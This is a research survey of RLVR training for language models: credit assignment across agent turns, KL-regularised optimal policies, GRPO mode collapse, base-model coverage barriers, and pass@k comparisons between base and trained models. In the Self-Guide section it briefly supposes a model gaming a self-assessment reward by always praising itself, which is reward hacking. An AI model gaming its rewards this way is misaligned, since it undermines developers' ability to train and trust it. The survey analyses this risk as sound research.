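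On GAIA, Self-Credit scored 39.2% with Gemma4-E4B, 4.9 points more than GRPO. On another research benchmark, xBench-DeepSearch, it scored 16.7%, compared with 11.3% for GRPO. Matching turns takes no extra model calls, but Self-Credit's attempts were much longer. With the 32-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus, they averaged 39.4 turns, compared with 13.2 for GRPO.

### Using the model's judgement as a reward

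In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the model write a short assessment of its progress before each action. Their method, Self-Guide, scores each assessment +0.1 if it is positive, 0 if neutral and −0.1 if negative, then adds the sum of these scores to the reward for the attempt. GRPO computes one advantage from the total, so all turns still get the same credit.

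A model could exploit this reward by always praising itself. Over 50 turns, that would earn 5 points, compared with 1 for completing the task. Wang and colleagues limit the risk by phasing in the extra reward after training step 40 and phasing it out by about step 80.

On ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO completed 83.6% of tasks. Having the agent write an assessment of its progress before acting raised this to 92.2%, and also using the assessments as rewards raised it to 95.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from writing the assessments.

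### Why the gains cannot be ranked

For each method, the next table gives the success rate with GRPO and then with the method, both from the same comparison. All the models are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 72.8 → 86.7 | 77.6 → 90.8 | 56.8 → 67.4 | 66.1 → 75.2 | No extra model calls |
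| HCAPO | 72.8 → 87.0 | 77.6 → 91.4 | 56.8 → 68.5 | 66.1 → 73.8 | 8.3% of training time |
| GraphHCA | 71.1 → 95.7 | 73.4 → 96.9 | 64.1 → 81.3 | 75.4 → 82.4 | 0.06% of training time |
| GACA | 72.8 → 96.9 | 77.6 → 98.2 | 56.8 → 81.0 | 66.1 → 83.6 | 0.02% of training time |
| Self-Guide | – | 83.6 → 95.3 | – | 65.6 → 80.5 | An assessment before each action |

GRPO's score on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model ranges from 73.4% to 83.6%, a spread larger than most of the differences between the methods. In this setting, GraphHCA has the largest gain over GRPO and GACA has the highest final score, so the top method depends on whether one compares gains or final scores.

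GACA's lead over GraphHCA also depends on training length. Its 96.9% with the smaller model comes from the best checkpoint of a 300-update run. After 150 updates, the length of GraphHCA's training, GACA had reached 92.2%, below GraphHCA's 95.7%. The 24-point gap between GACA and GRPO is based on a GRPO score of 72.8% from an earlier paper. In GACA's own controlled runs, using only the advantage for the whole attempt gave 85.9%, 11 points below the full method.

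Copied baselines also make these methods harder to compare. The HCAPO and GACA papers both take GiGPO's WebShop results from the original GiGPO paper, but they quote different figures for the 7-billion-parameter model. The HCAPO paper gives 72.8%, just below HCAPO's own 73.8%. The GACA paper quotes the strongest published configuration, at 75.2%, which is higher than HCAPO's result.

Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment in language models to see how common such problems are. Of these, 40 included a baseline that scores whole attempts, and 39 tested the effect of the credit method separately. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget. Only 10 repeated the training to measure how much the results vary by chance, and 21 gave no estimate of uncertainty. The papers are not a random sample of the field, and a missing error bar does not mean that a method fails. Zhang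 removed an earlier table of gains from the survey because the experiments differed too much for a valid ranking. A fair ranking would require changing only the credit method while keeping the same model, data, optimiser, number of attempts, task version and verifier.

The controlled tests within each paper are more informative than comparisons between papers. Success fell when GraphHCA averaged differently, when GACA emphasised different turns and when Self-Credit selected different turns, with the rest of each method unchanged. These results are good evidence that dividing credit more finely helps models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on these tasks.

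This research doesn't show what developers of leading open-weight models do when they train agents. Researchers from Tencent, JD.com and Meta worked on HCAPO, GACA and Self-Credit respectively, but ran their experiments on other companies' models, Qwen and Gemma. DeepSeek's account of outcome rewards in R1 and the tests of a critic on Intern-S2-397B concern reasoning, not agent tasks. Yin and colleagues cite a 2026 technical report on Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, as a precedent for training a model to summarise its own history. Such summaries keep a long task within the model's context, but they don't by themselves divide the reward among turns.

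## Why should outcome rewards favour what the model already does?

Dividing credit more finely helps a model learn more from its attempts, but the attempts still come from the model, so a solution that never appears in them earns no reward. For a single prompt, we can calculate the effect of training exactly. It multiplies the base model's existing probabilities. This conclusion is weaker for a real network, which learns from many prompts with the same parameters.

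### The best policy under a KL penalty

Many versions of RLVR maximise the average reward minus a KL penalty. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ_y π(y) R(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the base model. The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the maximum in a few lines. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivation adds a multiplier μ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

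R(y) − β [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] + μ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) found solutions of this form in control theory, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), and researchers on language models largely rediscovered them.

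Suppose the base model solves a problem by method A in 8% of attempts and by method B in 2%, and gets it wrong in the other 90%. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. Before normalisation, the probability of each correct response is multiplied by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 and that of each wrong one by 1.

| | Base model | After multiplying | After dividing by Z = 1.639 |
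|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 8% | 0.591 | 36% |
| Method B | 2% | 0.148 | 9% |
| Wrong answers | 90% | 0.900 | 55% |

The success rate rises from 10% to 45%, but A is still four times as common as B. A third correct method with a probability of zero would stay at zero, since zero times 7.39 is zero.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. In the example, that means A in 80% of attempts and B in 20%. Of all the policies that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

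This optimum makes every correct response more likely, so it cannot reduce pass@k on any problem. It also multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts would then have a success rate of 18%. Under the definition of expansion with a budget of 1,000 attempts, that would usually count as a new ability. However, the formula describes the best policy, and training may not find it.

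### The success rate under GRPO

GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the gap between the advantages of a correct and a wrong response is 1/√(p(1 − p)) instead of 1. Mroueh puts these advantages into the formula for the best policy and repeats the calculation round after round. If p_ref is the reference policy's success rate and p_{n−1} the success rate after the previous round, the next one is

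p_n = 1 / ( 1 + [(1 − p_ref)/p_ref] × exp( −1 / (β √(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + c)) ) )

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With p_ref = 10% and β = 2, the success rate goes from 10% to 37%, 24%, 26% and 26%. It settles at 25.8%, a fixed point, meaning a value that the formula maps to itself.

With β = 0.5 and a starting success rate of 10%, dividing the reward by its standard deviation raises the success rate to 98.9% in one round, whereas the plain reward raised it to 45%. The standard deviation at 10% is 0.3, so dividing by it has the same effect as reducing β from 0.5 to 0.15. In later rounds, as the success rate approaches 100%, the standard deviation approaches zero and the penalty has hardly any effect.

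Mroueh proves that every fixed point is higher than p_ref. The exponential in the formula is always less than 1, and replacing it with 1 would give exactly p_ref. If p_ref is zero, the success rate stays at zero. Each round still multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so A remains four times as common as B.

The proof does not guarantee that training reaches a particular fixed point. There can be several (with β = 2, a success rate of almost exactly 100% is another), and for some values the success rate keeps oscillating. The analysis also leaves out clipping and assumes that each round finds the best policy exactly, although Mroueh shows that small errors change the result only slightly.

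In a test on school mathematics problems, GRPO raised the average success rate of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh tracked some of the problems individually, and those that started with a success rate of zero hardly improved. This fits the theory, but Mroueh measured each rate with 50 attempts, and 50 failures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The training run also used a sampling temperature of 0.1, at which a model rarely samples less likely tokens.

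### How a common method crowds out a rare one

In practice, training often doesn't preserve the ratio of A to B. One reason is that many systems drop the KL penalty. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that the objective is then just the average success rate on one attempt, or pass@1. A policy that always uses A scores as well on this objective as one that uses A in 80% of attempts and B in 20%. Lochab, Li and Zhang prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) that every policy that is always right maximises this objective. The policy a training run ends up with depends on the path it takes.

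That path favours the method that was more common at the start. Suppose a toy policy has three adjustable numbers, the logits of A, B and a wrong answer, and training follows the exact gradient of the success rate without a KL penalty. The gradient for each correct method's logit is that method's probability times the failure rate. A starts out four times as likely as B, so its logit initially rises four times as fast, and its lead keeps growing.

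| Success rate | A and B with the ratio preserved | A and B along the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 8% and 2% | 8% and 2% |
| 45% | 36% and 9% | 40.5% and 4.5% |
| 90% | 72% and 18% | 86.8% and 3.2% |
| 99% | 79% and 20% | 97.9% and 1.1% |

B gains at first, while both methods are replacing wrong answers. Later its share falls as A's grows, and B ends up less common than before training. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the speed of this process but not the path.

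Lochab and colleagues give the corresponding formula for GRPO. The expected change in log(π_A/π_B) in one update is

η × A⁺ × K × (π_A − π_B)

where η is the step size, A⁺ the advantage of a correct response and K the group size. The change is positive whenever A is more common than B.

Sampling also puts B at a disadvantage. In a group of 8 attempts, A appears at least once with probability 49% and B with probability 15%. When a group contains A but not B, the update makes A more likely, and B loses probability along with the wrong answers. Once B's probability is far below 1/K, where K is the group size, B hardly ever appears in a group and gets almost no reinforcement. Lochab and colleagues confirmed each of these steps in a small simulation with three correct outputs. Even when all three started with equal probability, GRPO amplified whichever one happened to be sampled most, and the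 policy collapsed onto it.

A KL penalty works against this process but does not remove its cause, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, so developers have to tune its strength. Dymetman shows how a weak penalty can fail. In his example, a model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the verifier accepts the nine of 27 possible sequences whose first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the base model's distribution over the nine, but it can be right almost every time by repeating one token.

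With β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three correct sequences whose tokens are all the same. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. With its wrong answers removed, the base model would put about 49% on the other six correct sequences. A policy that could represent this filtered distribution exactly also collapsed when the penalty was weak, because the early updates pushed so strongly towards correctness.

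If crowding out makes models lose rare solutions, giving those solutions more credit should help. Lochab and colleagues tested this with UCPO, a version of GRPO that keeps the total credit for correct responses the same but gives a larger share to those the model was less likely to write. They trained three models without a KL penalty and averaged their scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
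|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points, and pass@1 clearly fell only for the smallest model. This is good evidence that the way GRPO distributes credit among correct responses reduces these models' coverage to some extent. It is weaker evidence about solution methods, because the theory treats all solutions with the same strategy as one outcome, while UCPO weights individual texts. An unusually worded version of method A therefore also gets extra credit.

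### The base-model barrier

Crowding out applies to solutions that the model already finds. Solutions it almost never finds are hard to reinforce because the model needs many attempts to get a first reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) calculates how the number of attempts depends on the base model.

They study a simplified language model that writes N tokens, each chosen from k options. Every prompt has exactly one correct response. The features that the model computes from the text are fixed, and training adjusts only a final linear layer. Some setting of that layer separates the right token from every wrong one by a margin of at least γ. The theorem concerns prompts for which the base model writes the correct response with probability at least α. To raise that probability to 1 − ε on average, a form of policy gradient needs on the order of

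(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. A query is one check of one response. The term 1/α is the average number of attempts before the base model writes the correct response, so the cost is about 100 for α = 1% and a million for α = 0.0001%. A larger margin reduces the number of examples the model needs to learn from. The bound applies to an algorithm that keeps trying the same prompt until an attempt succeeds or a limit is reached. With only one attempt per prompt, the cost is on the order of 1/(αεγ²).

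If the base model does no better on a prompt than choosing each of N tokens at random from k options, α is 1/k^N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe such prompts as outside the base model's support. Reaching the correct response can then take on the order of k^N queries, which grows exponentially with the length of the response. For 128 tokens with 32 options each, k^N is about 5 × 10¹⁹².

Process rewards avoid this growth. If a checker can tell after each token whether the response is still correct, the model can search for one token at a time, like someone who gets feedback on each switch of a combination lock. In the worst case, this takes about N × k attempts (4,096 in the same example) instead of k^N. The base model only has to give each correct token a reasonable probability when all the previous tokens are correct. The theorem assumes a checker that never makes a mistake, but the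 trained process reward models that developers use do make mistakes.

The barrier also limits average performance over all prompts. If the base model does no better than random guessing on 5% of them, reducing the average error below 5% can take exponentially many queries. No algorithm that learns from outcome rewards and samples from the base model can avoid this in the worst case. Better supervised pretraining would help, but Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that removing the barrier this way takes roughly as many labelled examples as reaching the lower error through pretraining alone.

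They illustrated the theorem with a synthetic task of 128 tokens and 32 options per token. The prompts came from 32 clusters, and on four of these the base model had a less than 10⁻¹² chance of responding correctly. After 4,000 updates with 1,024 attempts each, training with outcome rewards had not improved the success rates on these four clusters, but training with process rewards had.

They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, using 64 attempts per problem. The trained model had higher success rates across most of the difficulty range, but neither model solved any of the hardest problems. This is consistent with a barrier but is weak evidence for one, because a model with a true success rate of 4% on a problem can still fail all 64 attempts, and Qwen3-8B also had training other than RLVR.

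Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs, checking responses and generating them. Their measure of the base model is the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best policy increases the probability of any response:

C_cov = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

In the example with methods A and B, the ratio is 36/8, or about 4.5. For the problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts, with β = 0.1, the ratio is about 18,000.

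Foster and colleagues show that a low base probability does not always mean that learning requires many reward checks. They assume that differences in reward are a linear function of known features of the responses, so scoring one response gives information about others. An algorithm that seeks out informative responses can then learn with a number of checks that does not depend on C_cov. But it still has to generate responses, and in the worst case every algorithm must generate on the order of min(C_cov, exp(R_max/β)) of them, where R_max is the highest possible reward.

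The intuition comes from a case where one hidden response has a high reward. To find it, the algorithm can either draw about C_cov samples from the base model or search through the possible parameters, which takes exponentially long when there are many of them. In RLVR, checking an answer usually takes little compute and generating a long response takes a lot, so the compute used for generation matters more.

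Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues replace this coefficient with a per-token one by letting the algorithm explore from partly written responses. The exponential scaling therefore comes from searching over whole responses, and process rewards are not the only way to avoid it.

### From one prompt to many

A language model gives every token some probability, so the claim that a solution with zero probability stays at zero never strictly applies to it. Training can raise a correct solution from a negligible probability to an observable one, which *The Invisible Leash* (2025) calls empirical support diffusion.

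A tiny chance of producing an outcome may still be of little use in training. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, prove that as a policy puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others. They trained a small network to navigate a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.4 for going to a nearby safe square. Under GRPO, the network soon went to the safe square every time and stopped trying to reach the goal, even though the larger reward was still available.

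The stronger objection to the single-prompt argument is that a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose a problem requires 20 steps of the same kind, and the model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem in 0.5²⁰ of its attempts, or about one in a million, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward. But training on one-step problems could raise the success rate per step to 99%. If the skill transfers, the model then solves the 20-step problem in 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its attempts without having been rewarded on it.

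Sharing parameters across problems could also protect rare methods. If method B is rare on one problem but is the only method that works on another, training on the second problem keeps reinforcing it. But an update that helps on one prompt can also reduce success on another.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, January 2026) proved that such transfer can happen with outcome rewards alone. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) In the task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point, and it earns a reward only if that answer is right. It may write down intermediate points first.

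Before training, the model has only a slight preference for moving forward along a chain instead of backward, and it often jumps to the other chain. The result depends on the training data:

- If a fixed share of the examples start close to the end of a chain, the model learns to move forward at every step with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The time required grows polynomially with n, and the skill works from any starting point, including ones far from the end that were not in the training data.
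- If every example starts far from the end, at a distance proportional to n, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

In the second case, the model fails to learn even though it often gets rewarded. A model that keeps jumping between two chains ends on the right one about half the time, but its early steps have almost no influence on where it ends, so the rewards contain almost no information about which steps were good. On short examples, a forward step clearly raises the chance of success, and because the same parameters control every step, the improvement carries over to long examples.

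This proof is compatible with the barrier theorem because the theorem describes the worst case, which can include hard prompts where skills learned elsewhere don't help. In the chain task, every prompt requires the same skill, and the base model already has a weak form of it. The proof covers only a one-layer linear transformer trained with exact gradients, but Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that dropped most of their simplifying assumptions.

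They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, in which finding one variable can require calculating many others first. They tested all the models on problems of complexity 15.

| Training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 (%) |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9 |
| Complexity 1 to 15 | 96.2 |
| Complexity 1 to 10 | 91.6 |

The model trained on complexity 1 to 10 never saw a problem as hard as those in the test, yet it did far better than the model trained only on problems that hard. Training only on very easy problems did not work either. The table compares training sets, not pass@k before and after training, so it shows transfer from easier to harder problems but does not establish expansion.

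## Given many attempts, does the base model match the trained one?

In most tests of open models, the base model usually catches up with the trained one when each gets tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, and it often ends slightly ahead. The trained model is much more likely to succeed on its first attempt. Researchers mainly disagree about how many of the base model's late successes are due to luck.

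### Curves that cross

The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared trained models with their base models on three kinds of task. Other teams had produced most of the trained models, using GRPO or a variant of it.

| Task | Base models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
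| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. In mathematics, each model usually made 128 attempts per problem on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the two small competition benchmarks, AIME and AMC. The temperature was 0.6 and the length limit 16,384 tokens. Yue and colleagues also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which picks each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens that makes up 95% of the probability.

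The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models' pass@k rose faster as k increased and eventually exceeded the trained models' on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of 272 questions that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128, or roughly 24 questions. On AIME 2024, the trained models Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B initially led by up to nearly 30 points but ended behind. The pattern was the same on the programming and image tasks.

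On a single problem, the two models' pass@k curves cannot cross, because the model that is more likely to succeed in one attempt is also more likely to succeed at least once in any number of attempts. So if the curves averaged over many problems cross, training must have made some problems easier and others harder. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three problems. One model solves each problem in 50% of attempts. Another solves two of them in 90% of attempts and the third in 0.3%. The second model has the higher pass@1, 60% against 50%. But in 256 attempts it has only a 54% chance of solving the third problem, so its pass@256 is 85%, while the first model's is practically 100%.

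Yue and colleagues list which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one stretch of LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

The trained model may fall behind because its attempts resemble each other too much at a temperature of 0.6. Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, measured by entropy. This improved its pass@k slightly, but it still fell behind the base model.

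Yue and colleagues also calculated how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model. On two AIME problems, these responses were about as probable per token as those the base model was most likely to generate. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Two problems are limited evidence for that conclusion, although it fits the pass@k results.

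### Longer training and other algorithms

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
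| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on the test problems and reduced coverage by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the test problems, where pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Most of the loss in coverage therefore came while the model was improving mainly on the problems it was trained on.

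Changing the algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with PPO, GRPO, DAPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and ReMax, another method without a critic. On the test problems, pass@1 ranged from 23.8 to 28.1, which is 41 to 45 points below the base model's pass@256 of 69.1. They treat this score as an upper bound and conclude that all six algorithms fall far short of what the base model can do.

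That gap compares one attempt with 256, so it measures reliability, not lost coverage. These short training runs left coverage almost unchanged. With 256 attempts per problem, the six trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the test problems, and three of them matched or slightly beat the base model. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, the gap between one attempt and 256 was only 21 to 23 points, and all six had slightly higher pass@256 than the base model.

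When Yue and colleagues added a weak KL penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower, although in theory the penalty should help preserve coverage by keeping the policy close to the base model. Sampling 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 a little, but not to the base model's level.

### Problems gained and lost

A small change in average coverage can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *The Invisible Leash* counts them separately, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and up to 2,048 on the other benchmarks in the table. It counts a problem as lost if only the base model solved it and as gained if only the trained model did.

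| Trained model | Solved by both | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 23 | 16 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 104 | 83 |

Every trained model stopped solving more problems than it started solving. This includes ProRL, which Nvidia trained for an unusually long time. However, the base and trained models in each pair both solved most of the problems that either could solve.

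Some of the changes are noise. If both models solve a problem in one attempt out of 1,000 on average, each has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. The problem then has a 23% chance of looking lost and a 23% chance of looking gained, although training changed nothing. Chance affects both columns equally, so it can't explain an imbalance as large as 175 to 48, but it could easily explain 23 to 16 or 104 to 83.

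Kim and colleagues suggest that the losses occur because hard problems often give no signal, which leaves the easier ones to determine the update. If that update happens to make the rare solution to a hard problem less likely, nothing corrects it. They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 256 attempts per problem. The success rate rose by 36.6 points on training problems that the base model had solved in 65 to 128 of its attempts, and by 0.5 points on those it had never solved.

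Their evidence that performance on hard problems got worse is weaker. The base model had solved 18 test problems in only 1 to 4 of its attempts, and the trained model never solved 3 of these. But a model with a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of 256 attempts 37% of the time, so we would expect a few such drops even without training.

Two small studies from 2026 suggest opposite answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems before and after 200 training steps. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while the number of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 20 to 19. Verma inferred from this that longer training would only sharpen the model further, and cancelled a planned run. The pass@k curves cross, but the difference at 64 attempts is a single problem. Verma calls the result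 decisive for that training setup but not a general law.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through its training and tested it on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, so coverage did not shrink. Pass@256 was measured on 128 problems, so the model solved three more, 124 instead of 121. The first checkpoint was already 200 steps into training, so the study does not compare the trained model with its base model.

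Bangera and Gupta nevertheless conclude that training only sharpened the model. They argue that the high coverage at the start proves the knowledge was already there. This is plausible for the 121 problems, but it cannot explain the three additional ones, which could be new solutions or sampling luck. They also argue that the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors did not change during training, but this concerns one kind of error and does not settle whether the model can solve more problems.

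### Why distillation is different

Distillation trains a model to imitate responses written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model scored clearly higher at every k. They conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacks, while RLVR only selects among patterns the base model already has.

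Kim and colleagues asked whether the gain came from the teacher's way of reasoning or from its knowledge. They compared three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

- the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B
- DeepSeek's distilled version, trained on 800,000 responses that probably contained new mathematical knowledge
- their own distilled version, trained only on problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, with solutions written by a different teacher, QwQ-32B

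Kim and colleagues designed their own distilled model to learn the teacher's style of reasoning without any new knowledge. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but with more attempts the base model caught up and then overtook it, as in RLVR. DeepSeek's distilled model stayed ahead of the base model throughout. On AIME 2025 it solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model, and doubling the base model's attempts did not help. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation improves coverage only when it brings new knowledge.

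The experiment shows that imitating a teacher is not enough to raise coverage, but it does not isolate knowledge as the cause, because the amount and difficulty of the data also changed. Their own version was trained on at most 30,000 responses, all to problems the base model could solve. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's version leads by four problems out of 30.

*The Invisible Leash* makes a closer comparison, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from the same problems either by imitating written solutions or through DAPO. Across six mathematics benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem, imitation gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. The paper attributes the difference to the training objective. But the written solutions also contained information that the model had not produced itself, while DAPO had only the model's own attempts and their scores, so the comparison does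 not separate the effect of the objective from that of the added information.

### How often a guess is right

All the mathematics comparisons so far count an attempt as successful if its final answer is right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that picked one of these 1,000 numbers uniformly at random on each attempt would be right at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − 0.999^k.

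| Attempts | Each attempt right with probability 1/1,000 | Each attempt right with probability 1/200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 128 | 12% | 47% |
| 256 | 23% | 72% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 99% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

With 1,024 attempts per problem, random guessing would get about 19 of the 30 AIME problems right. With 8,192, the most that *The Invisible Leash* used in mathematics, it would get practically all of them right. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the base models in that study, scored 100% on AIME 2025 with 8,192 attempts. We can't tell from this score whether it reasoned correctly on every problem.

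Language models do not guess uniformly. Flawed reasoning tends to produce plausible numbers, so it may reach the right answer far more often than once in 1,000 attempts, or never. The right-hand column shows the effect of a modest increase in that rate.

Luck also helps the base model more than the trained one, because the base model's answers vary more, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gains nothing from more attempts. *The Invisible Leash* reports that on AIME 2024, the entropy of the final answers was 2.37 for the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and 1.12 for the trained model, DAPO-32B.

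### Requiring correct reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that correct answers reached by faulty reasoning hide a real gain from training. One example is an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B got the right answer, 480, even though it wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the intersection of its diagonals on the curve instead of at the origin.

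They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. The formula is the same as for pass@k. In the earlier example with 2 right answers in 8 attempts, pass@4 was 0.79. If only one of the two has correct reasoning, CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 35/70 = 0.5.

There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. It checked each solution three times for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts. They calculated the results under three rules, accepting a solution if at least one, a majority or all of the three judgments were positive. They also read some hard cases themselves, especially those in which the judge had rejected every solution with a right answer.

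The main comparison was between the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and DAPO-32B. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, but DAPO-32B stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data was collected, so the base model could not have memorised them.

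The gap did not appear on MATH500 or AMC 2023, where the base model also found sound solutions when it had enough attempts, or on Minerva, where the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to DAPO's training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. There was also no lasting gap in mathematics between Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and the model it started from, which had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wen and colleagues suspect that the distilled model had already learned most of what answer-based rewards could teach it.

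The judge is a weakness of this method. It could reject a solution for leaving out steps, and the base model writes much shorter solutions. *The Invisible Leash* reports that on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B averaged about 1,200 tokens and DAPO-32B about 6,900. If the base model finds only one sound solution in 1,024 attempts, a single wrong rejection makes a solved problem count as unsolved. Wrongly accepting solutions would favour the base model, since one flawed solution that passes the judge is enough for the problem to count as solved. Taking three judgments from the same model reduces random errors but not the errors it makes consistently.

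### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO can favour sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same probability for flawed reasoning. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. With large groups and a reward standard deviation of σ, the average advantages are

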